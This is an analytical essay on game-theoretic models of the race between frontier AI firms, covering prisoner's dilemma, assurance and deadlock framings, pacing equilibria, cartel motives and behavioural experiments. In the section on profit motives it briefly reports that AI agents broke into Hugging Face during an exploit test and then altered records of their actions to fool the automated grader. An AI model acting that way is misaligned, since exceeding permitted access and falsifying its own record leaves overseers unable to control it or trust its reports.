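Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made much the same argument four years earlier with three small games. In her arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building, and a player that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is the dominant strategy, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In her suicide race, any building destroys everything, so both players lose 10 if either builds, and each builder loses 1 more. A player who understands this game doesn't build, even if the other player does.

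Her third game has a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds, and otherwise plays out as the arms race. Its payoffs are halfway between those of the other two games:

| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds alone (T) | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build (P) | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only the other builds (S) | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The right-hand column is an assurance game with a confidence threshold of 80%. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is below 45% and an assurance game if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, a player does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The 45% threshold is much higher than the 10% in the later post because doom in Grace's game is about as bad as victory is good. She stresses that she made the numbers up, and that human extinction is really far more than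 ten times as bad as the cost of the research.

Grace also tried a more detailed model in which each player divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capability, and half of the player's safety work also protects the rival's system. The player's best choice is to work only on safety, even though this gives up any chance of winning, because making the rival's system safer is worth more to it than that chance. The example depends on the rival using the safety research, and Grace says that her models probably aren't very good. She offers them as evidence that the best response to a racing rival is less obvious than people assume.

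*AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) returns to the objection that the companies are plainly racing, so it must be a race. In its analogy, cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this doesn't prove that a city gains by joining in.

### When a lead is worth less than it seems

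*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), is mainly about states, but much of its reasoning applies to firms. It begins with the payoffs that supporters of racing have in mind and revises them in three steps:

| Revision | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payoffs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Joint racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A lead is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
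| Cooperation brings added benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The type of game depends only on the order of the payoffs. The starting payoffs and those in the second row make a prisoner's dilemma. The third row is a borderline case in which a firm facing a restrained rival is indifferent between racing and holding back. The last row is an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the added danger only from P, which makes the dilemma worse for both sides but doesn't change the type of game. Their conclusion therefore depends on a smaller prize for racing alone and a larger one for joint restraint, whereas the LessWrong model's conclusion depends on the danger to a lone racer.

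They say racing adds danger partly because it shortens the time available for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Much safety research is also about working out when a system is becoming too dangerous, and a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped can make little use of the answer.

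Proponents of this view doubt the value of a lead because a firm may need a very large one to dominate its competitors, and large leads are hard to keep. Catching up may cost less than pushing ahead, since a follower can train on the outputs of the leader's model. Well-resourced attackers could also steal the model. AI that speeds up AI research might widen the gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and with them its advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise describe the contest between states as a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. They assume that states put survival first, which a firm's investors might not do.

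Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a player should race if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a player that refrains makes its opponent less likely to race. Askell and colleagues allow for the same effect when companies move in turn. A firm's decision then depends on how much more likely its rival is to hold back if the firm holds back than if it races.

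A firm's influence on its rival can make restraint worthwhile at much lower levels of confidence that the rival will hold back. In the LessWrong model with a 12% chance of misalignment, a rival might be 60% likely to hold back if the firm does but only 20% likely to if the firm races. Holding back would then have an expected payoff of −0.78, compared with −0.90 for racing. The firm should therefore hold back, even though 60% is well below the 81% threshold that applies when its choice doesn't affect its rival's. How much frontier firms influence each other is an empirical matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum supported their view by arguing in 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, citing low government investment and the free movement of talent. That argument has little bearing on companies already competing to build it.

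### How the game changes with the assumptions

In the LessWrong model, the two players are equals. Suppose one firm has an 80% chance of winning if both race. The crossover does not move, but with a 20% chance of misalignment, the leader's confidence threshold rises to 56% and the laggard's falls to 24%. The leader needs more assurance because it gives up more by holding back against a rival that races. If the chance of misalignment is below about 6%, the leader prefers joint racing to joint restraint.

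Firms may also disagree about whose system is safer. A firm that puts the chance of misalignment at 20% for its rival's system but only 8% for its own expects to gain 0.2 by racing alone. It will race even if the rival promises to hold back, and a rival that sees this will race as well. In her essay for Time, Grace imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and he trusts himself to do it more carefully than Bob would. One person who overestimates his own care in this way is enough to start a rush.

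A lone racer might really be safer, too. The post assumes the same chance of misalignment whether one player builds or both do, but a firm without a rival close behind has more time for testing. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. If the chance of misalignment is 12% when both firms race and 8% when only one does, racing alone is worth 0.2 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The temptation to race alone disappears only if the technology is dangerous even to a developer under no pressure.

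The post further assumes that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. A reply in the comments considers what happens if a loser's misaligned system can also cause a catastrophe. Let λ be the probability that it does so when the winner's system is safe. With L = −W, holding back becomes the better reply even to a racing rival once p exceeds

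**W / (λ|D|)**

and the game turns into harmony. If λ is one half, this happens at a 22% chance of misalignment. If λ is 1, it happens at 11%, which leaves an assurance game only between 10% and 11%. When each firm's system is a separate source of danger, a firm removes some of that danger by staying out, whatever its rival does. The game then goes almost straight from prisoner's dilemma to harmony, as in the public-goods example where each firm's restraint counted separately.

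There may also be no single winner. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its customers, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead. If winning and losing both matter half as much while the catastrophe stays as bad, the crossover falls from 10% to about 5%, so weaker first-mover advantages favour the assurance view. But a perpetual race consists of many steps, each with its own gain and danger. The same two firms could be in a prisoner's dilemma over a routine release and an assurance game over a much riskier training run.

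The value of a pause is perhaps the least secure of the assumptions. Setting R at 0 means that a firm neither gains nor loses by joint restraint. With R left free, the crossover becomes

**p\* = (W − R) / (W + |D|)**

If joint restraint lets firms keep earning from existing products and reach safe AI later, R might be 0.5, and the crossover falls to 5%. If firms must keep paying for computing power they cannot fully use, R might be −0.5, and the crossover rises to 15%. Some people would also count delay as a personal loss. Grace mentions the hope that advanced AI will greatly lengthen human life, in which case a pause could be fatal for people who would otherwise have lived to benefit.

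Firms may not want joint restraint at all if they would lose a lot by pausing and the danger is low. With R at −0.5, both prefer joint racing if the chance of misalignment is below about 5.6%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which each round is a deadlock of this kind. A player gets 2.4 for developing unsafely while the other is safe, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. The experimenters chose these payoffs. Unsafe play also adds to a private risk that builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe do better in total than two who are always unsafe only if that risk can reach about 13%. Even then, unsafe development has the higher immediate payoff in every round.

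## The case that firms have no shared interest in slowing down

Firms in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game would all be better off if everyone slowed down. Some investors, economists and commentators deny that this is true of AI firms. One group thinks the danger is so small, and the benefits so large, that a joint slowdown would hurt the firms and everyone else. Others think the leading firms would gain from a slowdown, but only because it would protect their profits.

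### Faster progress as a gain for everyone

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out the first view in a June 2023 essay. Shin (2023) reports in Fortune that he thinks AI could lead to shared wealth and far higher productivity. SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) adds that he expects it to solve many of humanity's old problems. Andreessen argued that software has no goals of its own and therefore no motive to kill anyone. He wanted large AI companies to build as fast as they could, provided governments did not shield them from startups and open-source projects.

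His partner Ben Horowitz worries more about concentration. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a discussion published by the firm, he defends open models, which anyone can download and run, as critical for security, innovation and competition. The discussion also covers what would happen if a few frontier firms dominated AI. Horowitz believes the AI market is still in its earliest stages. If he is right, most of the money is still to be made, and a slowdown would postpone it for every firm.

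In The Free Press in the summer of 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much." He grants that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt, but points out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. Someone could accept this forecast and still wish that the firms would stop. His column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, which The Free Press ran in March 2026, comes closer to denying a shared interest. According to its subtitle, government brakes on AI are tempting, but America's enemies won't apply any.

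Some suppliers also oppose a slowdown. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) names Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as the dissenter when other industry leaders backed pacing. Nvidia sells processors to competing AI firms, so it can profit from the race whoever wins.

### Deadlock in numbers

The LessWrong model can represent this first view. The original post made losing (L) as bad as winning (W) is good. Suppose instead that the loser keeps a decent business in a growing market, and that the chance of misalignment (p) is low. With W = 1, L = −0.2, a catastrophe payoff D of −9 and p = 2%, the payoffs are:

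| | Firm B holds back | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | 0, 0 | −0.38, 0.80 |
| **Firm A races** | 0.80, −0.38 | 0.21, 0.21 |

The ranking is T > P > R > S, which makes the game a deadlock.

The mild cost of losing matters as much as the low danger. If no catastrophe happens, a firm in an even race expects half of W + L. When L is −1, that comes to nothing, so any danger at all makes joint racing worse than joint restraint. When L is −0.2, it comes to 0.4, and the firms prefer joint racing as long as

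**p < (W + L) / (W + L + 2|D|)**

which is about 4.3% with these numbers.

An optimist as thorough as Andreessen might make L positive, arguing that even the losing firm benefits from what the winner builds. If L is 0.4, a firm that stays out while its rival races gets 0.21. Joint restraint gives each firm 0, so it is then the worst of the four outcomes.

The foreign competition Cowen warns about can make two American firms prefer that both race, however dangerous the technology is. If a foreign firm will build an equally dangerous system when the American firms don't, joint restraint gives each of them the payoff from someone else winning. With L back at −0.2 and p raised to 12%, each firm expects −0.73 if both race and keep the foreign firm from winning, and −1.26 if both stand aside. Two firms that fear the technology would still rather race, but this preference depends on the foreign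 firm being able and certain to take over.

Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that the investment advice he has received from people concerned about AI safety is mostly bullish, and that advice such as buying Nvidia shares has paid off. People can give such advice without thinking that p is low. An investor who sees a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would make all wealth worthless can still do best by buying shares for the other 80%. The danger has little effect on the investor's choice, much as it has little effect on a firm's choice when its rival is racing anyway. High share prices are therefore weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone, though they may be better evidence about smaller accidents.

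### What assurance and enforcement would do

Assurance doesn't help in a deadlock. With the payoffs in the table, a firm gains 0.59 by racing instead of holding back if its rival races, and 0.80 if its rival holds back. A rival's believable promise to hold back therefore makes racing more attractive.

A penalty of more than 0.80 for racing would make both firms hold back, but each would end with 0 instead of 0.21. Firms in a deadlock would therefore oppose the penalty, although firms in a prisoner's dilemma might welcome it. A government could not justify the penalty to firms in a deadlock as a benefit to them, so it would have to argue that racing harms others.

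To see how large that harm must be, let G be what everyone outside the two firms gains from a race that ends well, and E what they lose in a catastrophe. Weighing everyone's gains and losses equally, joint racing does more harm than good if

**pE > (1 − p)G + 2P**

where 2P is the firms' combined gain, about 0.42 in the example. If outsiders gain nothing from a successful race, a 2% chance of catastrophe justifies the penalty once E exceeds about 21. If they gain 5 units, E must exceed about 266. Andreessen would put G very high and p close to zero. Someone who fears human extinction would put E far above 266. They could agree on every payoff to the firms and still disagree about whether to stop them.

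### How an agreed slowdown can raise profits

Firms in a deadlock would have no reason to want rules that slow them all down, yet several AI company leaders backed pacing in September 2026. Some critics suspect commercial motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic and other established companies would benefit from Amodei's proposals, though it allows that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

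Andreessen made a similar charge in 2023, using the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported bans on alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers profited because the bans shut down their legal competitors. Andreessen's bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a small group of approved AI companies.

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to limit competition, usually by producing less so that prices rise. AI firms compete largely by spending on better models, which wins them some customers from one another. If they all spent less, each could keep roughly the same customers and save the money. Existing models would also take longer to become obsolete.

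Suppose two firms split total sales of 20 and there is no danger. Racing costs a firm 4, and a firm that races alone takes three quarters of the sales. In the first column below, total sales stay at 20 however fast the models improve. In the second column, they rise to 24 if one firm races and to 30 if both do.

| Profit for each firm | Sales fixed | Sales grow with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 10 | 10 |
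| Races alone (T) | 11 | 14 |
| Both race (P) | 6 | 11 |
| Holds back alone (S) | 5 | 6 |
| **Game** | **Prisoner's dilemma** | **Deadlock** |

A joint slowdown is profitable if the two firms save more on research than they give up in sales growth. They save 8 in both columns but give up 10 in the second. If the market is young, as Horowitz believes, the second column fits better, and in that column a joint slowdown would lose money.

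In the first column, the firms want joint restraint even though p is zero, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. A cartel therefore needs a way to catch and punish members who cheat, and a law that binds every firm would provide one. Firms that want a cartel and firms that fear a catastrophe can both ask for such a law on the grounds that no firm can slow down alone.

A cartel must also stop outsiders from taking its customers. The American Conservative argues that new companies could not afford to comply with onerous regulations, and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. But in the passage it quotes, Amodei asks for regulation that targets frontier companies. Small firms could escape such rules, at least until they were close enough to the frontier to threaten the leaders.

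Open models would be harder to keep out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, lists a "regulatory moat" and a ban on open models among the ways to protect American AI companies, but he expects open models to keep thriving in countries without a ban. If he is right, a slowdown by the American leaders would give cheaper competitors time to catch up, and the leaders could lose more in sales than they saved on research.

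Critics also accuse AI companies of using the warnings as advertising. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that the company, then worth $965 billion, had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier. Critics call this "doom marketing", meaning that a company makes its products sound powerful by calling them dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* attacks Amodei's warnings about open models in similar terms. A company that warns of danger only to advertise its products gains nothing from a slowdown, so it could issue the same warnings even in a deadlock.

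### What a profit motive proves

The danger could be real even if firms have these motives, but the motives would make their calls for restraint weaker evidence of it. If a firm would call for restraint whether or not it believed in the danger, its call is not evidence of how large the danger is.

Other evidence doesn't depend on what Amodei wants. The American Conservative itself reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July 2026 test of their ability to exploit software flaws. To fool the automated grader, they then altered records of what they had done. The magazine questions the independence of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, because Open Philanthropy partly funds it. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. But Martin credits the postmortem to both METR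 and a second nonprofit, Redwood Research.

Opponents of a slowdown have money at stake too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Nvidia's sales depend on how much AI companies spend on computing. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount Andreessen's and Huang's reassurances for the same reason.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

A firm's motive is easier to infer from the slowdown terms it would accept than from its warnings. A firm that fears a catastrophe should accept a slowdown even if it loses money or its lead, and should want the slowdown to end once safety work has caught up, whereas a firm that wants a cartel should resist losing its lead and try to prolong the slowdown for as long as it is profitable. Support for restrictions on open models is consistent with either motive, because they remove a competitor and also prevent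 the release of systems that nobody can recall.

A government could test whether firms support a slowdown for profit by taxing away the extra profit. In the example with fixed sales, joint restraint raises each firm's profit from 6 to 10. If each firm had to pay a levy of more than 4 during the slowdown, neither would have a commercial reason to support it. A firm that still supported it would probably be worried about something other than profit. Opposition would be harder to interpret, since a worried firm might also need the money to satisfy its investors.

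The existing evidence is weaker than such a test would be. According to The American Conservative, Amodei has argued for more regulation since 2023, when he asked a Senate committee for a testing and auditing regime. Anthropic was much smaller then and had less of a position to protect, although a small company might also hope that rules would slow its larger rivals. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The size of the contract suggests that Anthropic wants more than good publicity, but it may also make Accenture reluctant to offend its client.

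Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Martin reports that AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay his company's listing. The fall in stocks is weak evidence that investors did not expect a profitable cartel, which should have raised shares in the leading firms. Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and companies that supply the industry would lose sales in a slowdown whatever its motive.

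A firm can also have both motives, in which case cartel profits would make a slowdown easier to sustain. In the deadlock example with a 2% chance of catastrophe, an extra profit of 0.3 from joint restraint would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and an extra profit of more than 0.8 would turn it into an assurance game. But customers would face higher prices and slower improvement, the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent.

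## How the level of shared risk decides which game is played

In Grace's example and the LessWrong model, a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe is high enough. If AI systems become more dangerous as they advance, neither game describes the whole race, and people who disagree about which game it is may be describing different stages of it.

### From deadlock to harmony

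In October 2026, people at an AI safety meeting disagreed over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tried to settle this with a game with only one variable. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which designs a better one in turn. Each player that starts gains 1 for itself alone and does expected damage r to both players.

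If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2r. The players are in deadlock when r is below one half, in a prisoner's dilemma when it is between one half and 1, and in harmony when it is above 1. But perhaps all such systems end in disaster or none do, so a second one adds no damage. In that case, no value of r produces a prisoner's dilemma. Both players gain from racing when r is below 1, and they are in a stag hunt when it is above 1.

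Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies in between. If the second system adds half as much damage as the first, the payoffs are R = 0, T = 1 − r, P = 1 − 1.5r and S = −r, and the players pass through all four games:

| Damage (r) | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Deadlock |
| 0.67 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 to 2 | Assurance game |
| Above 2 | Harmony |

Two people may therefore agree about the race's structure but give it different names only because they disagree about r. The game is crude, however, because each player makes one all-or-nothing choice, while real firms choose a speed and can change it when they see what a rival does.

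### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

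A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It could then come at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard depends on how far above the threshold that firm is. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because the firm's existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. When both race, they move at speed 1 and keep rising further above the threshold. When both pace, they move along the threshold at speed g and run no risk. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if waiting is profitable.

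The danger grows as a race goes on, so the model converts it into an effective hazard, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is really worth. The two paths are then easy to compare. For each unit of current profit, a firm expects

Joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much if

**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**

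The right-hand side is the extra growth the firms get by racing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, they gain from racing and will not pace.

Now suppose that the rival will race whatever happens. A leading firm that slows to speed g gives up growth of (1 − g)α, while its rival's progress hurts it in either case. It will slow down anyway if λ is above (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs give three regimes:

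| Effective hazard (λ) | Which ways of playing are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The middle regime is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because firms take business from each other. If β were zero, a firm's best speed would not depend on its rival's, and no firm would need assurance.

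The upper cutoff applies to a leader because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the hazard is no smaller. But its rival becomes the leader, and above the upper cutoff the new leader has its own reason to slow down.

### The example in numbers

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* sets the discount rate at 3 and the effective hazard at 0.9, which is between the cutoffs and so puts the firms in the middle regime. If the firms start level with each other on the threshold, each expects a payoff of 0.4 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.3448 if both race.

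Suppose instead that one firm is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to speed 1/2, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again too. The leader has then given up its lead for only a short period without danger, and its payoff is 0.3396, lower than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start.

If the rival also slows once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader. A leader unsure which kind of rival it faces should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will slow too. This threshold is low because a failed slowdown loses the leader little and a successful one ends the danger permanently.

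The units in the example are arbitrary, but the first cutoff can be expressed as an annual chance of disaster. For firms that care only about profit, this cutoff is higher when joint racing adds more to profit growth. If racing made profits grow by an extra 50% a year, these firms would prefer to pace only if the chance of disaster exceeded one in three each year. If it added 5% a year, the cutoff would be about 5%.

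### Faster safety progress and greater patience

Pacing firms move only as fast as the threshold rises, so they give up less growth when safety progresses faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Racing also becomes less dangerous because racing firms pull ahead of the threshold more slowly, and the effective hazard drops from 0.9 to about 0.26. That is still above both cutoffs, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress always favours pacing if each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the last.

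Safety progress cannot rule out racing if the danger is mild. In the example, the hazard is about 6.4 times the distance above the threshold. If it were less than 4 times that distance, racing would remain an equilibrium no matter how close g came to 1.

Patience matters because the danger builds up during a race, and a patient firm gives more weight to what happens later. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the threshold, patience would make no difference.

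*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a preliminary model of rival states in which safety research can increase the total danger. When a technology becomes safer, a state may deploy a more powerful and riskier version that it would otherwise have held back. Further improvement reliably reduces the danger only beyond a certain level of safety. Safety research raises a threshold below which nothing can go wrong in one model, while in the other it improves the odds that a risky deployment goes well. Firms that cannot tell where the threshold is are closer to the second case.

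### The threat of renewed racing

The ability to respond to a rival does much of the work in these results. Suppose each firm had to choose speed 1/2 or speed 1 at the start and keep to it forever, and that the hazard above the threshold were constant. With the other numbers unchanged, the payoffs would be:

| Hazard | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
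| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.222 | Assurance game |

The games change at the same cutoffs as before, 0.5 and 1.0. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm gets 0.400 if both firms pace and 0.417 if it races while its rival paces, so two firms that chose only once would both race. If firms can change speed, however, pacing is an equilibrium, because a rival that sees a firm speed up does the same. The firm that sped up first then gets no lead and ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.400.

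This is the conditional strategy from Skyrms's repeated game, which game theorists call a grim trigger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that, when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the strategy works if and only if each firm does at least as well under joint pacing as under joint racing, both now and at every capability level the firms will later reach. The threat to race is credible in this range because racing is the best reply to racing. Above the upper cutoff, a leader would not want to carry out the threat, but pacing is an equilibrium there without it.

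The condition leaves out T because retaliation in the model is immediate. If a rival needs a full round to respond, let δ be the weight a firm gives to each round relative to the one before. Restraint then holds if

**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the discount factor δ must be at least one half to sustain cooperation, as in Skyrms's repeated game. Shorter rounds bring δ closer to 1, and in the limit cooperation requires only that R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, be larger than P, the payoff from mutual defection. A firm that can hide its progress delays its rivals' response, which lengthens the round and lets the firm keep part of the temptation payoff.

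Cartels need a way to retaliate against cheaters. Oxera's *The ties that bind* (2008) describes retaliation as an important condition for tacit collusion too, in which companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. But a price war costs companies money, whereas renewed racing exposes both AI firms to disaster. Both would then gain by stopping again, and a firm that expected them to stop quickly would have less to fear from restarting the race.

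Firms that cooperate this way may also settle on something less safe than pacing. In the part of the middle regime where r + λ is below α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept some risk of disaster.

People seem to respond to a rival's last move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Participants who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development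 more often.

The risk in the experiment was private, so the results are better evidence about retaliation than about a danger that rivals share. They still cast doubt on the idea that people adjust their choices closely to the level of risk. The level of risk mattered more in an accompanying simulation, where higher-earning strategies tended to spread. Always playing unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy. However, the simulation matched the participants best when the spread of strategies depended mostly on chance rather than on these differences in earnings.

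### When the race has a decisive last round

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race with no finish line, in which firms earn profits until a disaster ends them. If a single advance could win the race permanently, a firm about to make it would not fear retaliation, and restraint would unravel as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

Firms don't need to know when the last round will come for this to happen. Let w be the chance that a firm that breaks away wins for good before its rivals can respond. If it fails, everyone races from then on. Even a firm that cares about the future as much as the present will break away if

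**w > (R − P) / (T − P)**

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, w has to exceed one half for a firm to gain by breaking the pact. If a decisive win is worth 10 instead of 4, w only has to exceed one in eight. A firm that believes recursive self-improvement might give the first developer a permanent lead could easily estimate w at more than one in eight, and it would then break a pact that had held through years of ordinary releases.

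A large lead can weaken retaliation long before the last round. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a preliminary model in which a leading state might pay a laggard to stay out of the race. Once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Sharing research works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again. When the stakes are high, the states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Firms could copy the research-sharing arrangement only if the leader were willing to give away part of its lead.

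### When habits outlast the game that formed them

Conitzer uses a story about two tenants who share a house to show how players can get stuck in a race. Both like candles, and the house may be built of extremely flammable material. If one tenant lights a candle, the other can't save the house by leaving his own unlit, so he may as well light it. Neither would take the risk if he lived alone. For years they lit tiny candles that did no harm, so each still expects the other to light one now that only large candles are available.

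AI firms may have learned to race in the same way, when their systems were less dangerous. In the middle regime, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so firms can keep racing because they still expect their rivals to race, even after joint restraint has become possible. Their behavior with earlier models is therefore weak evidence of how they would act with much more dangerous ones.

Waiting for the danger to change the game would be risky. If the hazard in the example rose steadily from zero to the upper cutoff of 1.0 over one unit of time while both firms raced, the chance of disaster along the way would be 39%. Firms can also wait too long to slow down. If they are far above the threshold, they may prefer to keep racing because safety would catch up only after a long and dangerous pause. In the example, this happens at a distance of about 0.65. Firms that raced there from the threshold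 would have about a 7% chance of arriving without a disaster.

### More firms, unequal firms and unknown hazards

The model has two firms. Suppose a third joined, and each rival's progress reduced a firm's profit as much as the single rival's did. With α = 2 and β = 1, joint racing would bring no profit growth, so joint pacing would be better at any hazard above zero. A leader would still gain 2 units of growth for each unit of extra speed, so the upper cutoff would stay at 1.0. The outcome would therefore depend on what firms expect of one another at any hazard between 0 and 1.0. Firms would gain more from joint restraint than in the two-firm model, but each would need to be sure of two rivals instead of one.

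Retaliation is also less targeted with several firms, because renewed racing punishes those that kept the pact as well as the one that broke it. Economists generally find that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) list the number of competitors first among the relevant factors. Every firm in the model responds to incentives, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* Fudenberg and Koh also study a rival that may never stop.

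The two firms are identical except that they may start at different capability levels. A large lead makes restraint harder. In the example, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing than by slowing at once, even if it is certain that the rival would pace after catching up, because it would lose too much while waiting.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states and gets the opposite result. Each side either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. In one winner-takes-all version, if the leader would win 80% of the time when both sides make the same choice, it pauses whatever the laggard does, as long as the harm from losing control is at least 0.27 times the value of a safe win. The laggard also pauses only if the harm is above 1.8 times that value. Between those two levels,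 the leader pauses and the laggard races. The results differ because a leader that pauses in this model can still expect to win, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* its lead shrinks for as long as it waits.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that both firms know the hazard exactly. If one put it at 0.4 and the other at 0.9, the first would race and the second would have to respond. Uncertainty favours racing even when the firms agree. Suppose both think a constant hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.7. The average is 0.9, but they value racing as if the hazard were about 0.68, because most of the expected profits from racing come from the case where the hazard is 0.1. If pacing carries no risk, its value is the same in both cases.

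A disaster costs these firms only their own future profits. Firms that also counted some of the harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace. Suppose the hazard is constant and a disaster costs a firm an additional M times the value of its business under pacing. The lower cutoff becomes

**(1 − g)(α − β) / (1 + M)**

In the example, the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if the additional loss equals the value of the business, and to 0.05 if the loss is nine times that value.

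## What leadership and catastrophe are worth to a frontier firm

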